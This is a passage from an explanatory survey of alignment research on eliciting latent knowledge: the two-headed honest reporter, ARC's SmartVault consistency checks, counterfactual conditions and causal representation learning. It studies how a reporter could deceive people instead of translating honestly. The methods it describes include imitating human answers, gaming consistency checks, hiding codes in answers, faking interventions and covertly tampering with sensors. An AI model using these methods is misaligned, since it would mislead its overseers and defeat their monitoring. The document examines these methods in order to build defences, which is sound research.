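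He then restates the agreement condition as a single answering head plus a yes-or-no check that must return "yes" on every training input. The honest model uses the check to compare the honest answer with the predicted human one. A human simulator can use it to check some other condition. Stating that condition takes extra bits, but the simulator saves all the bits of the world model that the condition determines.

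For instance, it could require its world model to be logically consistent. The honest model can impose this condition too, alongside agreement between the heads, but the two savings may overlap. Suppose, hypothetically, that consistency alone saves 6,000 bits and the two conditions together save 12,000. Adding agreement then saves only 6,000 more bits, which is less than the honest head's 10,000. Hubinger suggests a training rule with several rounds of conditions, so that the honest head could also take fewer bits once consistency is in place. He hadn't worked this out fully and wasn't sure it would be enough.

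A human simulator can undermine this method more by using the training data. It could require the world model to predict one part of every training input from the rest, such as the end of a video from its beginning. This requirement takes few bits to state but determines most of the world model, probably including how people talk, so requiring the two answers to agree would save few additional bits.

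Hubinger proposes applying the check to all possible inputs instead of only the training inputs. Most possible inputs are nonsense that no world model could predict, so the human simulator would have to specify which inputs are realistic. That may take almost as many bits as the world model. As a loophole, the simulator could apply the prediction test only to inputs that carry a particular cryptographic signature found in the training data, because a signature is easy to recognise. The loophole closes if the part of training that searches for violations never sees the training data and so can't produce signed examples, but Hubinger fears that this may make the method almost impossible to implement.

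### People with rocks for brains

Checking every possible input also causes problems for the honest model, because people would misjudge some of those inputs. The check must therefore apply only to situations a person should be able to understand. Hubinger has no efficient way to specify this restriction, although he suspects that one exists and that the problem may not matter.

More seriously, the second stage can fill the world with people who understand nothing, so the check never applies and the model passes automatically. Hubinger calls this the rocks for brains problem. Such people would not fit the training data, but they still undermine the calculation. A condition can't save more bits than it takes to describe the simplest people who satisfy it, and people with rocks for brains take very few bits to describe.

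Hubinger considers this basically fatal to the repaired version, just as the trick with the training data is to the original. To avoid the problem, he suggests checking agreement only on basic facts about the world, if developers can define "basic" without referring to a model of people. He doesn't think that would be very difficult.

He also finds that agreement is easier to reach if the people in the model avoid complicated situations. If they never choose to live for a million years, the model doesn't have to work out what someone that old would say. Christiano had already suggested holding the honest head fixed while training adjusts the other parameters towards agreement, so that making the world simpler brings no benefit. Hubinger uses a version of this idea in his analysis and gains a factor of two against the problem, which may not be enough. One step of his version is probably impossible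 with a neural network.

Finally, splitting a model between two stages may itself require extra bits. Hubinger thinks developers could fix this by training networks that can grow and penalizing them in proportion to their size.

One reader of the post objected that the method only makes sense for questions with a single honest answer, such as "How many chairs are in this room?" A question like "How should I go about designing a chair?" has many, and choosing among them requires knowing what the person asking cares about. An honest head that chose well might therefore do something close to predicting the person. Christiano replied that training should penalise only answers that are clearly wrong. An AI debate could then settle which answer is best overall, using the honest head to check the plain facts.

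### When the AI and the human have different concepts

So far the honest head has only had to put the world model into words. If the AI and the human have different ontologies, the honest head also needs the correspondence c. The human simulator uses c∗ instead, which requires the human's world model W. Christiano therefore compares the honest head and the human simulator again.

- To get the direct translator, training specifies the AI's world model W′ without its people, the correspondence c, and the function Answer. It then fills in the people on condition that their predicted answers agree with the translated ones.
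- To get the human simulator, training specifies W′ without its people and the function Answer. It then fills in the people and W on two conditions. The people's predicted answers must agree with what W implies about the video, and W must fit W′, for example by predicting roughly the same observations in the training situations.

Most of the bits are common to both, so the comparison comes down to how many bits c takes and how many W takes once W has to fit W′. This requirement can greatly reduce the number for W. If W takes 50,000 bits on its own, but only one in 2⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ candidate models fits W′, the human simulator needs only 5,000 bits for W, and the direct translator loses if c takes more than that. The consistency condition was supposed to offset the extra bits that honesty requires, but it also reduces the bits that the human simulator needs.

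Christiano suspects that W is easier to specify than c. People may have arrived at their picture of the world by looking for a simple one that predicts well, so a training process that prefers simplicity might well find the same picture. He sees no similar reason why a preference for simple correspondences would lead to c. But he says that the comparison is hard to make without concrete examples and that his argument feels shaky. If training specified c first, c might narrow down W enough to offset the added complexity of specifying c.

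*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano, gives a concrete example. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. The AI models every cell. The human sees only a 1,000 by 1,000 picture, updated every 10⁸ steps, in which each pixel shows how many cells are on in a block of 10⁷ by 10⁷ cells. The human thinks in terms of "still life", which stays the same, "soup", which churns unpredictably, and "gliders", small shapes that travel diagonally.

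To answer questions such as whether some soup will grow, the AI has to learn the rules of the grid and what the human means by soup. It then needs very few extra bits to forecast the grid, add up the cells in each block and draw the inferences a human would. This gives the right answers until some soup regulates its own cell count and so looks like still life. The AI then reports still life, even though its own forecast includes every changing cell. If the human was relying on a wall of still life to protect a glider, the soup could get through and knock the glider off course.

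The example also shows why it is hard to find c by adding simple consistency requirements. One such requirement is that translating a state and then forecasting it in human terms gives the same result as forecasting first and then translating. A correspondence that sends every state to an empty grid meets this requirement, because an empty grid stays empty. Penalising translations that seem unlikely to the human can count against honest ones. Some patterns in the grid keep producing gliders, and a human who doesn't know about them would give almost no chance to a billion gliders coming out of the soup, even when that is about to happen.

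### What became of the idea

The ELK report superseded this work later in 2021. It keeps a related strategy of penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. Like the two heads, this penalty is meant to favour a reporter whose success depends closely on the particular model it reads. A human simulator needs little more than the forecast video, which many predictors could supply.

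Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample that resembles Hubinger's attack through the check. A bad reporter could memorise what the predictor should look like, answer exactly like a human simulator when given that predictor, and give nonsensical answers when given any other. It avoids the penalty because it works with only one predictor. Memorising the predictor takes few bits if the predictor is simple to describe, as when a few physical laws govern a huge number of atoms.

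They still see significant promise in the strategy when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they think is typical. Two entries described in *ELK prize results*, ARC's report on a contest for new proposals, try to strengthen the strategy by also penalising reporters that developers could easily adapt to work with many predictors.

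## Checking answers against each other across situations

The human simulator answers questions about each video independently of the others. Christiano and colleagues propose to exploit this by running the same predictor on many inputs and penalising the reporter when its answers together form a pattern that people find implausible.

In the simplest case, a person compares two runs of the SmartVault with nearly identical actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter describes tampering only in that run, it may be mentioning tampering only when a person could detect it. The person can suspect this without knowing what happened in the other run.

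### The torn screen

An invented example shows what such a check can catch. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 runs, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. The screen tears visibly in half of these thefts, so the owner gets 100 videos with a tear and 900 without. The owner doesn't know how many thefts there were, but knows from testing that such screens tear half the time. About 100 of the 900 videos without a tear must therefore come from thefts.

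The direct translator reports those 100 thefts. A human simulator that has to answer yes or no reports none, because the chance of a theft in any one clean video is 100/900, or about 11 per cent, so "no theft" is always the better guess. The owner can tell that zero is wrong without knowing whether a theft took place in any particular clean video.

This check only works if the reporter has to give definite answers. A human simulator that gave probabilities could answer "11 per cent" every time, and its answers would add up to 100 thefts. The developers can avoid this by asking about one sampled course of events at a time.

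Even then, the reporter can easily cheat by labelling a random 11 per cent of the clean videos as thefts. The total comes out right, but most of the thefts it reports never happened. The table gives the expected results for the 900 clean videos.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator | Random 11 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts reported | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| Real thefts among them | 100 | 0 | 11 |
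| Safe runs called thefts | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 | 177 |

The cheat passes the check that the human simulator fails, although it gets more answers wrong.

The owner can make cheating harder by adding checks. Suppose half of the clean videos were recorded at night, but 80 of the 100 torn screens were found in night videos. If a screen is equally likely to tear by day or by night, there should be about 80 hidden thefts at night and 20 by day. A reporter that labels 11 per cent of all clean videos as thefts, regardless of the time, reports about 50 for each period and fails the check. But it can pass by labelling 18 per cent of the night videos and 4 per cent of the day videos as thefts. Each new check makes cheating take more work, so the proposal depends on whether cheating ever takes more work than translating honestly.

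### How the penalty works

Christiano and colleagues give an algorithm for the general case:

1. Choose a quantity that people can describe in words, such as whether a thief took the diamond, and list its possible values.
2. Run the predictor on many inputs, drawing one course of events each time, and ask the reporter which value fits best.
3. Turn the counts into a probability distribution, and have a person judge how implausible it would be for a good predictor and an honest reporter to produce it.
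4. Multiply that judgement by a constant and add it to the reporter's ordinary loss.

Quantities picked at random would expose a bad reporter only slowly, so they suggest looking for the ones most likely to expose it. They also expect conditional probabilities to be more useful than plain totals. For instance, people know that a block in one place now will probably still be there a moment later. Where people can't put a number on such a relationship, the check could use a looser belief, such as that one event makes another more likely, or that the chance is between 20 and 60 per cent.

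People's beliefs about such relationships contain errors, so a strict check would penalise honest answers that contradict those errors. A very loose check would accept any answer. Christiano and colleagues haven't solved this problem, but they don't regard it as the main obstacle. Even if they had a check that an honest reporter passed exactly, they wouldn't know how to use it to train one.

### A correlation that exposes the human simulator

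Their own worked example uses a correlation instead of a total. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over some set of inputs, the SmartVault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping him and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2 per cent of the time.

In some runs the SmartVault repeatedly accesses one location in memory (feature X). This looks harmless, but it can corrupt neighbouring locations and so begin to corrupt the camera. The predictor accounts for this and gives tampering a 49 per cent chance when X is present, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe in about half of those runs. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they still give tampering a 1 per cent chance and expect the diamond to look safe in 2 per cent of them.

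The human simulator explains the predictor's forecast videos as a person would. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond concludes that the SmartVault either stopped the robber or tampered with the sensors, and finds the two equally likely. Since one explanation is enough, the person almost never infers both. For 1,000 runs with X, the reporters' answers are roughly as follows.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
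|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 490 | 250 |
| Robber stopped | 10 | 250 |
| Both | 5 | 5 at most |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 5 | about 60 |

In the direct translator's answers, tampering and stopping the robber are unrelated, but in the human simulator's answers, each makes the other much less likely. This negative correlation comes from how people reason backwards from a video, not from anything in the vault, so developers could penalise it.

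The two events might really be related, for example if the SmartVault has the resources to do only one of them. The human simulator would still produce the stronger negative correlation, as long as the diamond looks safe more often than people expect. With other features, people may expect the diamond to look safe more often than it does, and developers would then penalise a positive correlation. They can find out which case applies by running the reporter on a random sample of inputs.

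### The "look consistent game"

Once training includes such checks, a bad reporter can no longer succeed just by imitating human answers. It has to give answers that pass every check a person can apply, which Christiano and colleagues call playing the "look consistent game". They ask whether a cheating strategy exists in this game and, if so, whether a reporter could carry it out with little computation.

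They suspect that there is always a cheating strategy. If there were none, consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth, but people usually have to choose between several consistent stories, partly by trusting simple models that have worked before. Friedl and colleagues proved that a dishonest agent can get a perfect score from feedback on behaviour, but their model scores one answer at a time, so the proof doesn't directly cover checks that compare many answers.

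Christiano and colleagues sketch how a reporter might cheat on the correlation check. The reporter starts with the human simulator's answers and looks for a feature of the current run, such as X, that would make a human simulator produce a suspicious correlation between two other facts. It then changes its answers about those two facts to shift the correlation in the opposite direction, without changing its predictions of what the camera shows. It repeats this with other features until the penalty is small enough.

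Such a reporter could even score better than the direct translator, because it can add positive or negative correlations, whichever the check penalises less. Ideally, honest answers would get the lowest possible penalty, but this is hard to arrange when people's model of the world has systematic errors. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this problem is fatal.

Cheating could still take too much computation to be worthwhile. If developers choose sets of inputs at random, the reporter can't predict which other situations its answer has to fit, and there are exponentially many possibilities. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about powerful provers who try to convince a much weaker verifier. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two provers who can't communicate have to give consistent answers whatever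 the verifier asks each of them. In general, they can't construct a consistent false account even with exponential time, so honesty is the best strategy for a much wider range of problems than with a single prover.

But whether answers look consistent to people depends mainly on how people model the world, and that model may be tiny compared with the predictor. If the predictor is large enough, honest translation would take more effort than cheating, because the effort of cheating depends only on the human model. In the torn-screen example, cheating requires knowing the proportion of thefts, but not finding a thief in the predictor's state.

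The correlation cheat requires finding out whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe when X is present, and the obvious way to do that is to run the predictor several times. Christiano and colleagues point out that a model of intermediate size might do instead, since any errors it reveals in the human model are probably real. They suppose that the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. If the compute for a run is proportional to the size of the model, 1,000 runs of the intermediate model take 2,000N, or two billionths of the compute for one run of the predictor.

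Christiano and colleagues call their argument that cheating could take little computation "very far from watertight". It shows that this could happen in some possible worlds, but they think there may well be a consistency check that gives direct translation a large computational advantage. A smaller advantage could also be useful. If direct translation were a convenient shortcut to consistent-looking answers, the best-scoring reporter would at least be able to translate honestly, even if it sometimes did something else. Developers might then be able to extract the translator from it.

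### Similar worlds, similar answers

Some entries in ARC's contest relied on comparisons between situations. Sam Marks won a prize for suggesting that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes only slightly. In his example, thieves carry out a series of thefts, each time raising a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. Raising the screen takes 1 second in the first theft, 0.5 seconds in the second, 0.25 seconds in the third, and so on. By the tenth theft it takes about 0.002 seconds, which we can suppose is fast enough to happen entirely between two frames.

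The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, so the direct translator's answers for them are almost the same. The human simulator's answer is that the diamond is gone in attempts one to nine and safe in attempt ten. This answer changes abruptly because people infer the state of the world from the picture. The picture may change smoothly as the world changes, but a person's conclusion flips when the last trace of the screen disappears from the footage.

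Developers could find pairs of inputs for which the predictor's activations (the numbers it computes internally) are close together, and penalise the reporter if its answers are far apart. They would ask only questions whose answers people expect to vary smoothly, such as where an object is or which way it faces.

ARC objects that similar activations needn't represent similar worlds. For example, a predictor might represent the world as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to one sentence barely changes the list but may greatly change the world it describes. The direct translator's answers would then often change abruptly, while a human simulator's might change more smoothly.

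Developers might respond by training the predictor to use a smoother representation, such as one in which the observations or the next state of the world vary continuously with the activations. ARC doubts that such a representation always exists, and notes that the world itself sometimes changes abruptly. For example, a slightly harder push can determine whether a ball near the edge of a table stays on it or falls to the floor. ARC has not found a definition of continuity under which the direct translator is reliably smoother than the human simulator.

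A related proposal compares the AI's actions instead of its activations. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains that a tamperer may have to specify what the camera should show. If it specified something slightly different, the camera might show something physically impossible, and everyone would notice. People could then recognise covert tampering because it resembles the visible kind, even without understanding how either works. The torn screen is a convenient case because the hidden and visible thefts differ only in the tear.

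Some covert tampering may have no such visible counterpart. In an extreme example from the Alignment Research Center, an AI first computes a hash (a short code that changes if any part of the input does) of its next 50,000 actions, then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if it departs from them. Changing action 34,279 might otherwise have made the tampering visible, but now it stops the AI, so the visible version never occurs. A chaotic environment could have a similar effect without a device. If a different action at step 17 changes which actions are possible at step 140, the AI must prepare early for the exact tampering it intends, and a visible version could require quite different actions from the start.

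### Random answers and coded answers

Other entrants tried to exploit the fact that the human simulator gives identical answers about worlds that look the same. Developers could reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state does.

Random answers defeat this reward too. The reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed, a number that determines a series of random-looking choices, to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider compatible with the video. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state but still give no information about what happened in the vault. In the torn-screen example, this is the reporter that calls 11 per cent of the clean videos thefts. Because the state is its seed, it would pick the same videos each time someone asked. If human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation,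 so is this version of it.

More than a dozen of the prize entries therefore proposed training a second, auxiliary AI to do some task using the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when its answers help. In the most common version the task is to guess the predictor's activations, and in others it is to predict future observations or to protect the sensors. The direct translator's answers are simple and informative, whereas random answers may depend on the predictor's state in too complicated a way for an auxiliary AI with limited computing power to use.

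The reporter could instead use steganography, hiding a code in its answers. It can pass information about the activations to the auxiliary AI by varying an answer's wording without changing its meaning. When people are unsure of the right answer, it can also use its choice of answer as a code. Such a code could carry more information than honest answers do. In the torn-screen example, an honest yes or no about a clean video carries about half a bit, because the answer is "no theft" eight times out of nine. A code that used yes and no equally often would carry a full bit.

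Entrants proposed two main remedies. One is to strip out the wording or ask only questions with a few possible answers. The other is to check the answers for consistency, so that the reporter can't make up each one independently. In the torn-screen example, a code that used yes and no equally often would report 450 thefts where the owner expects 100. But a code that kept to the expected proportion could still carry half a bit per video, as much as the honest answers, and the reporter could use that capacity to send whatever information helped the auxiliary AI most.

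To pass stronger consistency checks, the reporter would have to encode information in its choice of an entire possible world that is internally consistent and agrees with the video. For instance, it could invent events on the far side of the moon, which are unconnected to anything else people ask about. Developers can avoid such irrelevant questions, but whenever people suspect tampering, many relevant facts are also uncertain, including whether tampering took place. ARC isn't sure that a reporter could do this encoding with a reasonable amount of computation, and it gave these entries prizes because defeating them requires the extra, pessimistic assumption that it could.

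### Using consistency to find the translation

Consistency could also help to specify a reporter, as in Christiano's two-headed proposal. Christiano and colleagues suggest a more general version in which training specifies only part of the reporter, and a search fills in the rest so that the reporter's answers are consistent with each other.

Suppose the predictor describes the world in terms of quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Specifying which arrangements of quarks are diamonds might take many bits. The reporter could instead record that a diamond is some arrangement that is rare, occurs in the Earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly, then search for a rule that fits. If these few facts single out diamonds, everything else people know about diamonds follows as a prediction, and each correct prediction is evidence that the rule is right. A human simulator has to specify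 all those other facts, so it could be longer than the direct translator.

Checking answers across situations could work when the predictor is very simple to describe, a case where the penalty on reporters that suit many predictors fails. But the search must exclude the human simulator. A rule for recognising whatever people would take for a diamond also finds something rare, hard and sparkly, so training has to specify a family of rules that excludes this one. Christiano and colleagues would let training learn that family instead of designing it by hand, though they aren't sure a suitable one exists.

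### Asking why the answers are consistent

Both reporters can give answers that match people's expectations, for instance that a dropped object usually falls. A good predictor must contain some structure that makes objects fall in its forecasts, and the direct translator's answers are consistent because they reveal that structure. The human simulator instead searches for a story that people would find consistent. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about using this difference to tell the reporters apart, although they admitted that the idea was vague.

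A reason for consistency can be thought of as a way to verify it. Developers can always verify consistency by running the whole model on many inputs, but sometimes there is a much shorter way. Suppose people expect that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. If the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between the two neurons, that connection explains most of the pattern.

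Training could then search for a reporter and a reason why it is consistent, and score the two together. The score could favour short reasons, in the hope that the human simulator would need longer ones, or reasons that depend more on the predictor than on the reporter. Christiano and colleagues also suggest treating the reason as evidence for the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the predictor's concepts to human ones. The evidence is strong if such a reason would be likely under that hypothesis and unlikely for a random reporter. If the reporter itself searches for consistent stories, its consistency is unsurprising and so is weak evidence. The cheat in the torn-screen example reports the right number of thefts because it has set its rate to match, so the correct count is no evidence that it can recognise a theft.

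The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later applied the same idea directly to the predictor. Developers start with cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces that appearance. In a new case, they check whether that explanation still applies. If it doesn't, they treat the case as suspicious, whatever the video shows.

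Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The picture normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. After the swap, it stays the same because the robber made the fake reflect light the same way. Even an atom-for-atom replica would count as an anomaly. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because their arrangement withstands small disturbances, but here the robber replaced every atom with another in the same position.

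The Alignment Research Center also describes a small test case in the Game of Life. Two sensors are at (25, 25) and (75, 75), and a glider takes 200 steps to travel from one to the other. In all the training examples where the sensors fire 200 steps apart, a single glider set off both. The task is to detect a new case in which two separate gliders set off the sensors with the same timing. The answers and readings are fully consistent in this case, so only the cause of the readings distinguishes it from the training examples.

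Nobody has a precise enough definition of "explanation" to make the method work in general. In *returning to arc*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that it still aims to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and use them to detect misalignment. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more detailed account by an ARC researcher, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but they have mostly put it aside while they work on explaining why models get a low loss.

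## Checking answers to what-if questions

Besides comparing different runs of the SmartVault, developers can ask how a single run would change if something in it were different. For instance, if a reporter answers that the diamond is on its pedestal, it should also answer that the diamond would still be there if someone removed whatever was in front of the lens. Christiano turned questions like this into a condition on the correspondence c.

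Let t be a change that people can describe in ordinary language, such as "suppose the camera turned a little to the left". A function f takes a history in human terms and returns the history with that change made. Another function, f′, does the same for histories in the AI's terms. The condition is

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

On the left, f′ makes the change in the AI's terms, then c translates the result. On the right, c translates first, then f makes the change in human terms. If both orders give the same result, c commutes with the change. The Game of Life requirement about forecasting and translating is a special case where the change is letting time pass.

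Developers could check this condition without labels, because nobody has to know which history is real. Unlike continuity, the condition also doesn't depend on a measure of how close two worlds are.

### Four states of a vault

An invented example shows how the condition separates c from the indirect map c∗. The diamond is either present or gone, and the camera is either clear or screened. The screen shows a picture of the diamond, so the video shows a diamond if the diamond is present or the camera is screened. The AI's model and the human's model both use these four states, so c maps each state to itself.

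The indirect map goes through the video. For simplicity, suppose it returns only the state a person would find most likely. Then c∗ returns "present, clear" whenever the video shows a diamond and "gone, clear" when it shows an empty pedestal.

The change "remove the screen" leaves the diamond as it is and clears the camera's view if the screen was blocking it. The table shows what each map implies about the diamond.

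| AI's state | c, in either order | c∗, change then translate | c∗, translate then change |
|---|---|---|---|
| present, clear | present | present | present |
| present, screened | present | present | present |
| gone, clear | gone | gone | gone |
| gone, screened | gone | gone | present |

The indirect map violates the condition only in the last row, the hidden theft. If we remove the screen first, the video shows an empty pedestal and c∗ returns "gone". If c∗ translates first, it returns a safe diamond and a clear camera. This translated state has no screen to remove, so the diamond stays safe.

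Using probabilities doesn't make c∗ consistent. Suppose a person who sees the diamond on video thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a hidden theft. Translating first and then removing the screen gives a 99.9 per cent probability that the diamond is present, while removing the screen first and then translating gives a probability of zero.

Other changes make c∗ fail the check even when there has been no theft. Suppose the diamond is behind the screen, and the change is "take the diamond away". If the change comes first, the video still shows a diamond, so c∗ returns "present". If c∗ translates first, the person imagines a diamond in plain view, then imagines taking it away and answers "gone".

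Developers would need a varied set of changes. Like the empty grid in the Game of Life, a map that sends all four states to "gone, clear" passes both tests above, but fails on "put a diamond on the pedestal".

### The AI's side of the equation

The table assumes that f′ is correct. People can supply f, because it describes changes to the world in terms they understand. But f′ has to turn one internal state of the AI into another, and nobody knows how to write "remove the screen" as a change to a long list of activations, so training would have to learn f′ along with c.

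A false f′ can then make c∗ pass. The false f′ uses c∗ to work out what a person would believe, applies the change to that belief, and picks any AI state whose video would lead a person to the resulting belief. In the hidden theft, a person believes that the diamond is present and the camera is clear. Removing the screen doesn't alter that belief, so the false f′ can leave the AI's state as it was, with the screen still up. Both sides of the equation then give "present, clear".

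The true map fails when paired with this f′. Changing the state and then translating it gives "gone, screened", while translating it first gives "gone, clear". The condition therefore tests c and f′ only as a pair, and both the true pair and the false pair can pass. Christiano found the approach appealing but could not see how to make it work, because it is hard to learn a transformation of the AI's states without carrying it over from the human model through c∗.

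In the four-state vault, c∗ still fails on one change, "put up a screen", whatever f′ is. Translating first gives "present, screened", but c∗ never returns a screened camera because no video in this vault shows one. To pass, a cheating reporter would need a way to detect that the question assumes a screen.

### Letting the reporter define the change

Abram Demski won a prize in ARC's contest for a proposal that uses the reporter itself to make changes to the predictor. ARC describes the following procedure:

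1. Pick a situation and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a what-if question of the form "what if the answer to question Q had been A?" The person can suggest one, or the developers can draw one at random.
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter answer A to Q.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what changed.
5. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state, and have the person judge whether the answers are plausible.

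The procedure relies on the direct translator reading the facts from which the predictor computes the footage, and the human simulator reading the footage itself. Changing a cause also changes its effects, but not the other way around.

Suppose a predictor stores the diamond's position for every second of a run. It computes each position from the one before, and each video frame from the position at that moment. A person asks what would have happened if the diamond had been gone at second 5.

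With the direct translator, the smallest change is to the stored position at second 5. Recomputing the rest removes the diamond from every later second, so the later frames show an empty pedestal. With a human simulator that judges each second from its own frame, the smallest change is to the frame for second 5. Nothing else depends on that frame, so the diamond is back at second 6. The reporter then describes a diamond that vanished for one second and returned, and the person marks the answers as implausible.

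The procedure makes most sense if the predictor is a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows showing which depend on which. In such a network, it is clear what to change and what to recompute. ARC gives two counterexamples for other predictors.

In one case, the reporter is not local. A local reporter bases each answer on a fixed set of the predictor's variables, such as those that store the position at second 5 in the example. But if a predictor stores a list of claims, the location of the claim about the diamond might depend on the order in which the predictor added claims to the list. An honest reporter would have to search for it. The smallest change that alters the reporter's answer might then only stop the search from finding the right claim, while the predictor still used that claim to compute everything else. The honest reporter could therefore describe an incoherent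 world. ARC doesn't think that developers can count on reporters being local.

The other counterexample is a reporter that fakes the interventions. It watches one fixed part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter acts as a human simulator. If something has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded what-if question and gives the answers a person would give if they had seen the footage and been asked that question.

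Step 3 searches for the smallest change that produces the required answer. For this reporter, that change is to write a code into the signal. Ten on-off values are enough to number 1,024 what-if questions, whereas moving the diamond in the predictor's state might require changing thousands of values. So the procedure selects the code and leaves the diamond where it was. The further answers all look plausible because they come from a model of what people find plausible.

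This reporter can also handle "put up a screen", the change that defeated c∗. The code includes the screen as an assumption, so the reporter reports a screened camera with the diamond still behind it, as the person expects. ARC considered other ways to define an intervention for a non-local reporter, and doubts that any of them work.

### Learning from changes that really happened

Both counterexamples arise because developers have to make the change inside a model whose workings they don't understand. In causal representation learning, which tries to recover the variables behind raw data such as images, researchers can instead use changes that happened in the world.

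Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, prove that such data can be enough to identify the hidden variables. They assume a system of n variables, each of which depends on its causes and on its own random noise. A function g, the decoder, turns the values z of all the variables into a picture x. The data are pairs of pictures, taken before and after an intervention on one randomly chosen variable (or on none). The noise in the other variables stays the same between the two pictures. The pairs come without labels for the variables or for which of them changed.

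Under certain assumptions, any two models that produce the same distribution of pairs have the same variables and causal structure, apart from the variables' names and scales. Brehmer and colleagues illustrate this with a row of falling stones. A model that numbers the stones from the front and records whether each is standing describes the same system as one that numbers them from the back and records whether each has fallen.

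The proof uses the same kind of condition as Christiano's. Let g and g′ be the decoders of the two models. The map

φ = g′⁻¹ ∘ g

takes a state in one model, draws its picture, and finds the state in the other model that gives the same picture. Because both models produce the same pairs, intervening and then applying φ must give the same distribution as applying φ and then intervening. Here the condition follows from the data, so developers don't have to learn an f′ that might be false.

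Each intervention sets its variable to a value that doesn't depend on the earlier state, so the matching variable in the other model must not depend on that state either. For real-valued variables, this is possible only if φ matches variables one to one without mixing them.

Brehmer and colleagues trained neural networks on this principle and scored how well each learned variable matched a single true one, with 1 as a perfect score. They got 0.99 on a toy system with two variables, 0.99 on rendered images with changing colours and lighting, and 0.97 on images of a robot arm pressing connected light switches. A similar method that assumed the variables were independent scored 0.35, 0.82 and 0.34. Their method worked reliably for up to about ten variables. It had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, which breaks the assumption that variables are real numbers.

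The theorem also requires that the data include interventions on every variable, and that each intervention cut its variable off from its usual causes. Brehmer and colleagues consider the second requirement arguably the biggest mismatch with the real world. They show that without it, a model with variables z₁ and z₂ can fit exactly the same pairs as a model with z₁ and z₁ + z₂. A vault model, for example, might then record the diamond's distance from the door or its distance from a movable pedestal, and we couldn't tell which from the pairs.

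### When the picture does not determine the state

For hidden thefts, the theorem's most important assumption is that the decoder is invertible, so no two states give the same picture. The map φ goes from state to picture to state, just as c∗ goes from history to video to history. When the picture determines the state, this process loses no information, and c∗ and c are the same map. The theorem therefore applies only where the human simulator would be right anyway.

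In the four-state vault, three states give the same video, so the decoder has no inverse and φ doesn't exist. Pairs of videos don't solve the problem, because the video changes from a diamond to an empty pedestal both when someone removes the screen after a theft and when a thief takes a diamond that was in plain view. Swapping "diamond present" and "camera screened" wouldn't change any rule about what the video shows.

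Brehmer and colleagues acknowledge that every causal variable has to affect the observed data. As far as they knew, no method in the field could detect a variable that didn't do so directly.

Some later theorems require less. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) deals with several views of a system, each of which may measure only some of the latent variables. So one camera doesn't have to show everything, but another view must show what it misses.

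Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, go further by allowing noisy measurements and variables with only a few possible values. They need neither interventions nor before-and-after pairs. Their theorem recovers the hidden variables and the causal relations among them, as far as data without interventions can fix those relations, for all but a negligible set of parameter values. Its conditions concern which hidden variables affect which measurements:

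- Each hidden variable must affect at least three measurements, arranged so that the measurements form two complete sets with one for each variable, plus some left over.
- The measurements that one variable affects must not all be among those that another affects.

The four-state vault fails both conditions because its only measurement, a video, depends on both hidden facts. An owner could meet both conditions with three noisy scales that respond only to the diamond and three noisy sensors that respond only to a screen. But those instruments would also distinguish a hidden theft from a safe diamond, unless the thief could forge their readings too.

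Even where the theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies, it identifies the variables and their probabilities, but not necessarily the state on a particular occasion. A doctor might know exactly how often each disease causes each symptom and still be unable to tell which of two diseases a patient has.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) keeps the stronger assumption. Its proof allows a very general relation between latent variables and observations, but requires that relation to be smooth and have a smooth inverse. None of these theorems makes it possible to recover a hidden fact that leaves no trace in the observations.

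### Undoing a change

Researchers have also used what-if questions to test and train language models. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a test called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, then changes the question and answers the new version, then reverses the change and answers again. It passes if its first and third answers agree, so researchers can score the test without knowing the right answer to any of the three questions.

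Lin and colleagues tried this on six models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and questions about short computer programs (CruxEval). On GSM8K, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorised answers. On CruxEval, consistency was generally higher than accuracy, and on MATH both were low.

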